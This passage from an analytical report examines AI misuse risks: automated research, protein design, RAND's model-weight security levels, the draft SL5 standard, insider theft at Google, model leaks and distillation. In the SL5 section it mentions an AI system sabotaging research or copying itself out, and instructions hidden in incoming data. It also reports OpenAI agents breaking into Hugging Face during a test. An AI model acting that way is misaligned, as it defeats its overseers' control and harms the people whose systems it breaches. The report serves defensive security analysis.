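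On a shorter version of the test with easier targets, the improved Qwen model closed an average of 53% of the gap between the raw models and their makers' versions. Someone who only wants an agent that can fine-tune a small model may therefore have little reason to steal one.

Even the frontier models made basic mistakes. Some tried one training recipe after another without looking at what the model they were training got wrong, and some failed to submit the finished model in the required format. Gao and colleagues had to add instructions against these mistakes before the sessions were good enough to learn from.

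### From a useful target to a harmful one

Choosing data, running the training and measuring the result take the same skills whatever the finished model is for, so an agent that can raise a score for honesty can in principle raise a score for something else. These experiments understate what a thief could do in one respect, because Chen and colleagues did not let their agents use a stronger model as a teacher, and a thief could use the stolen model as one.

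However, the agents had advantages that a harmful project may lack. They relied heavily on published research, and 98% of their methods against flattery used a version of one published approach. In a single trial run without the literature review, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. They also received a score for each idea within about an hour. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after days of work, since each attempt would take much longer.

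Most importantly, it's easier to change how a model behaves than to teach it something difficult. A small model that flatters its users can often already produce the right answer, so training only has to make it give that answer. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science require abilities that the raw models mostly lacked, and ten hours of training by the March agents added little. This problem would be worse for a system that designs weapons. A thief could reduce it by starting from a much more capable model, but such a model needs more chips to train and run.

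So the experiments support a limited version of the fourth condition. Someone with a good automated researcher could probably adapt an existing model to a narrow purpose if the model already nearly had the required ability and the results were easy to score. Harmful aims differ in whether they meet those requirements.

### Do general models make specialised ones unnecessary?

If general models were as capable in other fields as GPT-6 Astra is at hacking, indirect misuse would be much less worrying. Protein design is a useful comparison because biologists already rely on specialised AI models for it.

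OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design proteins through reasoning and ordinary code. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to one of five targets. The protein company Onava tested 322 of them in the laboratory, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%.

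Specialised models helped GPT-6.2 by choosing the amino acids (the building blocks of a protein) for each shape and selecting the designs that went to the laboratory. In a second experiment, OpenAI's models redesigned the binding parts of existing antibody fragments, and 70% of 182 new versions bound. That rate is much higher, but altering something that already works is easier.

The gap may be closing. On a computer test of building proteins around a fixed fragment, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, but an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. These designs have not been tested in a laboratory. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), on a Japanese news site, reports that OpenAI also cautions that its models are weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence and that some benchmark results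 may partly reflect memorization.

Anthropic had a general model, Claude, use the specialised ones. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) describes how Claude installed and ran openly available design models, then sent its designs to two outside laboratories. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound, and Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. Most of the targets differed from OpenAI's, so the higher rate does not prove that this approach is better. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories, thinks that general models, specialised models and automated laboratories all have to work together. OpenAI still offers GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for the life sciences, to organisations it has approved.

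In biology, then, specialised models still add to what general models can do, and a thief's easiest way to get them may be to download ones other people have built. In cybersecurity, a general model may be enough, but a thief might still want a specialised system because it could be small enough to run on a few chips, or because the thief could pass it to others without giving away the stolen model.

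### What research skill does not supply

An automated researcher can improve a model, but a working harmful system may also need data, tests, materials and people that the researcher cannot provide. How much each matters depends on the kind of harm.

| What is missing | Where it matters most | Where it matters least |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted data | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Fraud and mass persuasion |
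| Realistic testing | Weapons, and attacks on industrial equipment or well-guarded networks | Fraud, and attacks on common software |
| Materials and equipment | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Anything done entirely by computer |
| Trained people | Laboratory and engineering work | Fraud, and increasingly hacking |

Skilled training can partly make up for missing data. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, which cost about $18,000, nine agents looked for ways to train a model without the correct answers. Their best result almost matched a model trained with those answers, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 1 is a full match. But no training method can recover a laboratory measurement or an industrial design that its owner has never published. Fraud needs little such data, since examples of persuasive writing are widely available.

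An attack is hard to test when the target differs from anything the attacker can simulate. Someone can install common software on their own computer and test an attack privately, as often as they like. They usually cannot do that with a power station's equipment or a company's defences, and a failed attempt on the real target may alert the defenders.

Progress in biology is even slower. Laboratory tests take weeks, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, and binding to a target is only the first property to test. A useful drug must also be stable, avoid affecting other proteins and have the right effect in the body. A biological weapon would have its own long list of requirements, and a design that does well on a computer might fail any of them.

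Materials are the simplest of the four shortages. Research skill might help a group waste less, but the group still has to obtain restricted substances and suitable equipment, and each purchase is a chance for someone to notice. Cyberattacks and online fraud don't have this problem.

The shortage AI is most likely to ease is that of trained people. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes writing the working knowledge of a design campaign into a single prompt, after which Claude did the computer work that normally takes experts days. Someone with that knowledge still had to write the prompt, and staff at outside laboratories had to make and test the proteins. A legitimate company can hire such a laboratory, but a group with a harmful purpose would have to hide that purpose from the laboratory's staff or find skilled people willing to help.

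## RAND's study of how to keep model weights from being stolen

Stealing the weights is the most direct way for an outsider to obtain an automated AI researcher. In the RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) described 38 ways to steal a model's weights and five levels of protection against them. They judged that no developer could yet reach the highest level, which should stop the most capable states. AI developers still use these levels to discuss protection against theft. Developers have tightened their security since the study, but AI has also become much better at finding ways to break in.

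### Attacks and attackers

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It also searched the public record for cases in which someone had used each attack successfully, usually against targets other than AI companies. The 38 attacks fall into nine classes:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
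- stealing or guessing passwords and other credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around the main defences, for example through a less secure copy of the weights
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation
- reaching isolated networks or eavesdropping on equipment
- getting physical access to machines
- compromising the developer's suppliers
- bribing, threatening or planting employees

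A developer has to defend against all nine, because strong passwords do nothing to stop a bribed engineer.

The experts helped score how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the top operations of the most capable states. Eight attacks were probably infeasible for everyone except states, so a developer that prepares only for criminals could overlook them. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with ordinary security, so they are a guide to what different attackers can do and don't measure how likely someone is to steal weights from OpenAI or Anthropic.

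There is much better evidence about weak attackers than about strong ones. Sella Nevo, RAND's lead author, says in an interview that amateur and opportunistic attacks provide tens of thousands of examples a year (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). States keep their best operations secret, and the experts disagreed widely about them. Some thought that standard industry practice would stop any attacker, and others thought that nothing would. Nevo rejects the first view because known breaches rule it out, and the second because states have failed to get some secrets they wanted.

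RAND matched each class of attacker with a security level (SL). Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of the operation | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
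| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Tools that make copying harder, an insider programme |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

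The budgets can understate what states can do, because a state can reuse tools and access that it paid for years ago. The most capable states can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year. RAND says an SL4 system can "likely" stop most of the relevant attacks. For SL5, the highest level, it says only that a developer could plausibly claim that the system does this.

### Why the main defences work

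Cutting the number of people who can read the weights reduces the number who could steal them. Nevo gives the example of a chief executive who is 98% confident that each of 50 employees is trustworthy. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that at least one is not.

Requiring two people to approve any access helps because a single dishonest employee is no longer enough. The following figures extend Nevo's example, assuming that any two dishonest employees would find each other and that neither could trick an honest colleague:

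| People with access | Chance of theft if one person can act alone | Chance if two must collude |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 10 | 18% | 1.6% |

The 98% is illustrative and nobody has measured it, but the table shows how well the two safeguards work together. An honest employee might still approve a dishonest request without looking closely, so the second approver needs enough time and knowledge to check each request.

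Most researchers who need to use a model don't need to copy it, so a developer can give them an interface that runs the model or carries out approved experiments without letting them read the weights. Storing the weights on fewer machines also helps, because each extra copy gives attackers another target and the security team another system to watch.

A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while its answers are short, so a developer can limit outgoing data enough to make copying the weights very slow and still let the answers through. A limit built into the hardware keeps working even after an attacker has taken over the software. Some of RAND's experts considered this measure extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

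Such a limit does little to protect algorithmic secrets. RAND notes that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture and leave with it, and the same is presumably true of many training methods. A developer could therefore protect the weights well and still lose these secrets.

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. An attacker who controls the computer may then be able to read them from its memory. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware, hidden from the rest of the machine. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, although the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024.

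Isolation means that the machines holding the weights are not connected to outside networks. A remote attacker then has to get a person or a device into the building, or compromise something the developer brings in. This is much harder and riskier than an attack over the internet, but states have experience doing it.

Insider-threat programmes combine monitoring, security training and ways for employees to report their concerns. At SL4, the developer also occasionally tests employees' integrity. These programmes need to cover loyal employees too, because a recruiter can lie about who they are and what they want. For example, a foreign agent might pose as a campaigner for more openness in AI to recruit an employee who supports it.

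Since any of these defences can fail, RAND recommends several independent layers: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

### Why SL5 was out of reach

RAND concluded that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable states. Companies earn money by letting customers use their models online, so they cannot simply disconnect them. RAND recommended developing a device that would store the weights and use them to answer questions, without letting anyone extract them. It expected the most demanding measures to take perhaps five years to develop and install, and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies.

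States also have ways of finding flaws that companies cannot easily match. Nevo points to Chinese rules that require researchers and organisations with a presence in China to report software flaws to the government, which passes them to its hackers. A developer with three layers of defence might stop an attacker who knows one or two unpublished flaws, but probably not one who knows 50 or 100. States may also know about entire methods of attack before anyone else. In the mid-1970s, IBM discovered a powerful way of breaking encryption and discussed it with the US National Security Agency, more than a decade before outside researchers found it.

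RAND left out measures that would require entirely new research, so in its view SL5 depended mainly on engineering, money and time. A more recent attempt to write detailed requirements has found at least one problem that requires new research.

### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, has about 100 technical specialists from AI companies, government and data centres. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is a first draft of the requirements. It focuses on those that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and suitable chips.

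Their main example is a company close to fully automating AI research. Such a company would get more of a model's value from its own research than from customers. A model used only by its developer does not have to be online, which makes isolation more practical than it looked in 2024.

The draft design keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", small groups of machines inside a larger isolated network. Training and running the model both happen in the enclaves, where only code that the developer has tested and signed can run. The model's research experiments run in confined environments outside the enclaves, so an automated researcher could try out new code without giving that code access to the weights.

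Each enclave has to be in a single building, and staff have to carry any large batch of data between enclaves on encrypted physical media. This could make it impossible to train one model across distant data centres, because they normally have to exchange large amounts of data during training. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day, but call this speculative.

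An isolated AI researcher also needs papers, code and data from outside, and an attacker could hide harmful instructions in them. The draft requires automated checks and human review of everything that comes in, but Thiergart and colleagues say no existing method reliably detects instructions hidden by a sophisticated attacker, and that breakthroughs are needed.

People who enter the most secure areas unescorted would need the highest of five clearance levels and would have to work in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a company can vet people thoroughly enough without government help. The security guarantees for commercial AI chips also do not cover physical attacks, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for part of their protection. Chipmakers need years to change this, so developers have to ask for changes early.

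The AI system itself could also act as an insider by sabotaging research or copying itself out. Many defences against spies would help against this too, but the draft does not yet include measures designed specifically for it.

The protections the Task Force has in mind might still be a year away in March 2028, OpenAI's target date for a full automated researcher. In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's team proposes a national effort to have them ready sooner.

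### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required an upgrade to the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard once a model reached certain capability thresholds (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024, Anthropic described the controls it planned to use, many of which it already had in place. Employees would need a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval to get temporary access to weights, while researchers would use tools that gave them no direct access. Company computers would run only approved software. Anthropic also planned to plant fake model weights, so that any attempt to open them would reveal an intrusion.

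These measures resemble RAND's SL3, but Anthropic later narrowed the range of attackers its ASL-3 standard had to stop. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. In May 2025, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders too, and RAND's example is a senior member of the research team. Such a person may well count as sophisticated, in which case a developer could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

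After the change, Anthropic no longer promised in the standard to stop such people, which may simply have been more honest. This does not mean that it stopped defending itself against them. But the exclusion covers some of the people best placed to steal an automated researcher, since they know which files matter and how to use them. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and it now publishes detailed safety goals and reports on the risks from its models.

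OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026 in response to Astra's hacking ability. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection and encryption for the weights, and more monitoring. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

That pause makes the announcement somewhat more credible, because OpenAI gave up research time for it. But the list of controls is too general for outsiders to place on RAND's scale. "Enhanced" encryption could mean better protection for stored files or full confidential computing, and OpenAI did not say how many people can access the weights. Several of the controls also serve to contain Astra itself, which is a separate purpose from preventing theft.

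### AI that finds unknown flaws

RAND expected criminal groups to have a few unknown software flaws to exploit and states to have many. Astra could change that. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found and used two unknown flaws during a test that only required it to exploit known ones. It also found several flaws in a well-protected operating system and combined them to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

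RAND ranks attackers on a single scale, where groups with more money also have better tools and more access. A small gang with a model like Astra might find software flaws as well as some state agencies do, but it would still lack spies, legal protection and the ability to intercept communications. Developers may therefore need SL4's software defences against criminals as well as states, while its strongest physical defences remain mainly a precaution against states.

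States would mostly gain the ability to run more attacks. In the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, attackers got a hidden way into 18,000 organisations by tampering with a supplier's updates. They then installed malware in just over 200 of them, controlling each of those attacks by hand. AI agents could take over much of that work.

Extra layers also help less when flaws are easy to find. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through any one layer. If the layers are independent, the attacker gets through two of them 1% of the time and four of them 0.01% of the time. If AI raises the chance for each layer to 50%, the attacker gets through two layers 25% of the time, four layers 6% of the time, and even eight layers 0.4% of the time.

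Criminals would have trouble getting help from Astra. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests that used tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Requests it didn't refuse would still have to get past separate filters and account monitoring. OpenAI also restricts Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to approved users. None of these measures would stop someone who had stolen the weights, so one theft could make the next one easier. Open-weight models are also not far behind, so criminals may soon be able to download one with similar abilities.

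Defenders benefit from the same abilities, and at first they may benefit more. A developer can use a new model on its own systems before releasing it, with access to source code that attackers usually lack. It can also report flaws in common software, and each repair protects everyone who installs it. AI developers have many flaws to fix. Nevo calls the software and hardware used for machine learning "shockingly insecure", partly because companies have rushed to bring products to market.

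In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. Even so, it is evidence of weaknesses in a leading developer's test environment and in infrastructure that much of the industry shares.

Finding a software flaw doesn't help until people install the fix, and many take a long time to do so. RAND cites a breach at the password company LastPass that began with a flaw the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. Better software also doesn't prevent bribery or burglary. As digital attacks become harder, capable attackers will probably turn more to exploiting people and suppliers.

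### The cost in research speed

RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless access was limited to perhaps a few dozen people or fewer. Others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Good interfaces reduce this conflict by letting hundreds of researchers use a model that only a few can copy. Isolation is harder to achieve without disrupting work, especially for a company that trains its models across several sites.

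OpenAI's experience gives a rough idea of how much preventing theft can delay research. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved isolation, monitoring and the training that makes models respect restrictions. It held back some larger runs for longer, restarting one of them on 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experiments in September. Much of this delay was for controlling OpenAI's own models, so only part of it can be attributed to preventing theft.

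If a theft would erase a four-month lead, or about 17 weeks, a two-week delay for security is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of theft by at least 12 percentage points (2 divided by 17). If the theft would erase a year's lead, a cut of 4 points is enough. Security is therefore easier to justify for a powerful internal model than for one that competitors will soon match.

The calculation covers only the developer's own interests. If a thief used the model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would bear most of the harm, so a developer that considers only its lead will spend too little on security. RAND was unsure whether companies would develop the most demanding protections without outside pressure.

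## Insider theft at Google and leaks at Meta, Mistral and Anthropic

The best-documented losses from AI companies took much less skill than most of the attacks in RAND's study. An engineer at Google copied secret documents into a notes app. Someone, probably an approved user, posted Meta's LLaMA model on a public forum, and an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model from the French company. In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a report that outsiders were using one of its restricted models. None of these systems could automate AI research, so the cases are evidence of how models and secrets get out and who can then use them, but not of how much harm a stolen automated researcher would do.

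### How Linwei Ding copied Google's secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. He worked on the software that makes GPUs, the chips most companies use for AI, run efficiently in Google's data centres. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about them.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he made his first unauthorised upload on 21 May 2022. He copied text from internal documents into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google monitored certain transfers out of its network, but copying the text into Notes first helped him avoid immediate detection.

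He continued for about a year. Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing technology company, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent nearly five months in China from October 2022 and met potential investors for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023, he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. One of its documents mentioned experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

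### Nineteen months to find the theft

Google first caught Ding in December 2023, when it detected files that he had uploaded from China to a second personal account. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the files he had uploaded earlier to the first account. Later that month, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer. He also booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned.

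On about 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. It suspended his access, locked his laptop and searched his network activity logs, where it found the earlier uploads, which had begun nineteen months before. Camera footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door while he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

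Google was able to reconstruct the theft from its logs, but they had not alerted it in time. Ding might have gone undetected for longer if he had not publicly advertised his company.

Prosecutors and Ding's lawyers disagreed about how well Google had protected the documents. The indictment describes access to the trade secrets as limited to employees whose work involved them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied. When so many people can open a file, one more reader is unlikely to look suspicious.

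Ding's documents were also far too small for a limit on outgoing data to stop them. A page of plain text takes up about 3 kilobytes, so 14,000 pages come to about 42 megabytes, although PDFs with diagrams would be larger. A one-terabyte model is more than 20,000 times the size of the plain text.

### What secrets are worth without weights

The seven categories of trade secrets in the charges covered Google's own AI chips (TPUs), the machines that hold TPUs and GPUs, the software that divides work among thousands of chips, and a network card that moves data quickly between machines. They did not include a trained model.

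A rival could use such secrets to get more computing out of the chips it has. When a company trains a large model, thousands of chips each do part of the calculation and then exchange results. If the network is slow or a machine fails, the other chips may have to wait. Suppose a company's 10,000 chips spend 25% of their time on useful calculation (an invented figure). If better networking and scheduling raise this to 40%, they do as much work as 16,000 chips did before.

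This would be especially useful to Chinese companies, because US export controls limit which chips they can buy. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, thinks Chinese firms could use the systems Ding worked on to make up for their persistent shortage of good hardware. The secrets could also help someone who had stolen a model elsewhere. A state with one company's weights and another's methods for running large clusters could run more copies of a stolen AI researcher than with the weights alone.

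Stolen designs also save a rival from repeating failed experiments. Prosecutors argued that Ding could skip much of the design work for an AI supercomputer, which Google had spent a decade on. A good method for connecting chips may remain useful through several generations of models, whereas a stolen model falls behind once someone trains a better one.

A company would need more than design documents to reproduce Google's technology. To copy a TPU, it would need a factory that can make advanced chips, and some of Google's software would work only with Google's hardware. A new company could more easily reuse the general design of the GPU software. It would also benefit from having someone who understood how the parts fitted together. Ding told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputing technology.

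Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. The trial established that he stole the secrets and meant to benefit from them, but there is no public evidence that Zhisuan built a working system with them. The case is therefore much stronger evidence for the second of the five conditions, that someone else gets hold of the developer's assets, than for the third or fourth.

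### The verdict and the partial acquittal

Prosecutors charged Ding with theft of trade secrets and economic espionage for each of the seven categories of secrets. Theft of trade secrets requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner and knowledge that the owner will be harmed. Economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent connected with it. On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation.

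In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions but kept the other seven, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The espionage charges failed because they covered uploads made up to April 2023, while most of the evidence about the Chinese government came from that autumn and winter. In November 2023, Ding circulated a presentation that cited China's national AI policies. In December, he prepared an application to a state-sponsored talent programme, and a company memo discussed selling services to government agencies.

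Prosecutors replied that downloading the files in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria told them they had not presented the case to the jury that way. In his ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found that the later evidence suggested only that Ding wanted to "make money off the Chinese government". None of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to be affiliated with the government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

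On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, also reports that Ding was ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding had faced up to ten years in prison on each count.

The Justice Department is appealing to reinstate the espionage convictions, and Ding is appealing his conviction for theft, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus (a startup programme that had invested in it) and on three companies linked to MiraclePlus. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry objected and promised unspecified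 "necessary measures".

Going by the judge's findings, Ding wanted to start a company and later came to see the Chinese state as a possible customer. He was not a spy or part of a criminal gang. An employee with similar motives could sell an automated researcher to a state that had never planned to steal one. A developer that looks only for contacts with foreign intelligence services could easily miss such an employee, whereas also checking for undeclared second jobs might reveal them.

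### Meta's LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous forum. According to Futurism's *Loose Lips*, the source was most likely someone with early access.

The LLaMA leak was public from the start, so Meta didn't have to search for it. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted the model. But as CyberScoop reported, people could already get it through several torrents, which let users send pieces of a file directly to each other. No company controls all the copies, so Meta could not get them all deleted. It kept sharing the model with approved researchers and defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

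Users soon found ways around the hardware limits that had at first looked like the main obstacle to using LLaMA. In Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, a researcher named Biderman had pointed out that most people did not own the machines needed to run the largest version. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes one user who ran that version, with 65 billion parameters, on a single A100 data-centre chip. The programmer Simon Willison got the version with 13 billion parameters working on a laptop.

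At the usual two bytes per parameter, the largest LLaMA needs 130 gigabytes of memory, too much for a single A100, which has at most 80. Quantisation reduces the memory needed by storing each parameter less precisely, usually with a small loss of quality. At one byte per parameter, the model needs 65 gigabytes and fits on one A100. The smaller version needs only 26 gigabytes even without quantisation, so it could fit on Willison's laptop, which had 64.

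A leading model today would still be too large to run on a laptop. If its weights take up 2 terabytes, holding them requires at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 7 if quantisation reduces the weights to a quarter of their size, and running the model requires some extra memory. A small group could afford that many chips, but it could run far fewer automated researchers than the millions that Chan and colleagues estimated for OpenAI.

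The reported misuse of LLaMA was minor compared with the harms feared from an automated researcher. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, turned the 13-billion-parameter version into a chatbot, and users got it to write hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately, so even a perfectly enforced approval process might not have prevented the misuse.

### A Mistral model with a watermark

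In early 2024, a model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on 4chan, and users suspected that it came from Mistral. VentureBeat reported that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that the company could quickly start working with a few customers.

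Although the leaked copy was quantised, users found that it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model at the time, in most tests, according to The Decoder. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 did better. The leak therefore let the public run a model at least as good as Mistral's best open one without Mistral's permission.

Mistral had watermarked the model by hiding a mark in the copy that let the company recognise it. If each customer's copy has a different mark, the developer can also tell which customer leaked it. This may discourage a customer who cares about its contract, but it does not stop anyone from running the model. Mensch played down the loss by calling the model old, which a developer could not do if a partner leaked an automated researcher that was still its best system.

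### Anthropic's restricted model

In April 2026, Anthropic was letting 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, use Claude Mythos Preview to strengthen their security before a wider release. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic then said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to the model through a contractor's systems.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought something like this was bound to happen because thousands of people at those companies probably had access. Nevo's calculation about trustworthy employees supports this. If 2,000 people can use a model and each has a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. The 0.1% is invented, but even a very low rate of carelessness or dishonesty becomes a serious problem when so many people have access.

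Anthropic's statement concerned use of the model and did not mention stolen weights. The difference matters because when outsiders use a model on the developer's or a partner's machines, most of the developer's protections can still work. The developer can also usually cut off their access, leaving them with only the answers they had saved.

A developer might similarly offer an automated researcher only to selected partners. The weights would be less likely to leak than if the developer gave each partner a copy, as Mistral did. But anyone who gained access could have the researcher build a specialised system and download it, and that system would keep working after the developer closed the account.

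### Public leaks and secret thefts

After they leaked, LLaMA and the Mistral model were available to anyone with suitable hardware, including criminals and terrorists who could never have broken into a well-guarded company. A secret theft, by contrast, initially benefits only the thief and anyone the thief shares the model with. A state would not want to publish a stolen AI researcher, because that would help its rivals too.

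The owner has a better chance of containing a secret theft than a public leak, if it finds out early. The FBI seized Ding's devices and obtained the contents of his cloud accounts within about two weeks of Google's discovery. Nobody can do the same with thousands of anonymous downloaders. Even in Ding's case, investigators could hardly rule out that someone had kept another copy.

Defenders at least know about a public leak, so they can study the model, work out which attacks it makes easier and warn likely victims. After a secret theft, they may see only an unexplained increase in skilled attacks, and the developer may keep planning around a lead it no longer has.

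This difference also makes the public record misleading. A model leaked online is visible to everyone, and Ding drew attention to himself by looking for investors. A competent intelligence service would neither publish the weights nor look for investors. If there had been three secret thefts of weights, each with a 20% chance of becoming public by now, the chance that the public would have heard of none of them would be 0.8^3, or 51%. No state is publicly known to have stolen a leading model's weights, but this is only weak evidence that none has.

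A secret theft can also turn into a public leak. The thief has to store the weights and give access to some people, who could leak them through carelessness or for their own reasons. The original developer could not control how well the thief protected the copy.

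## Distillation campaigns against US AI developers

Someone who cannot steal an automated AI researcher may still be able to imitate it by collecting its answers and training another model on them. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. One experiment suggests that a copy made this way can learn to train small models for a set task, which is a narrow kind of AI research. It is much less clear that a copy can learn to decide what is worth researching.

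### How distillation works

In the terms of the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, the model that supplies the answers is the teacher and the model that learns from them is the student. Someone who wants to copy a skill, such as programming, goes through these steps:

1. Write thousands of prompts that exercise the skill, or have a model write them.
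2. Send the prompts to the teacher and save its answers, along with its reasoning if that is visible.
3. Throw out wrong and duplicate answers, for example by running the code or comparing a result with a known solution.
4. Train the student to reproduce the remaining answers.
5. Test the student on new tasks, and write more prompts for whatever it still gets wrong.

Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, collected about 283,000 correct solutions from each of two teachers for this kind of training.

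The teacher model can also grade the student model's attempts at problems. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes using these grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it could in principle overtake its teacher on tasks that are easier to judge than to do.

Distillation is a normal technique that developers often use to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distill other developers' models without permission. According to the Frontier Model Forum, how good the student model becomes depends partly on how many answers these companies can collect and how much compute they have for training. They also need a reasonably good model to start from.

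### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

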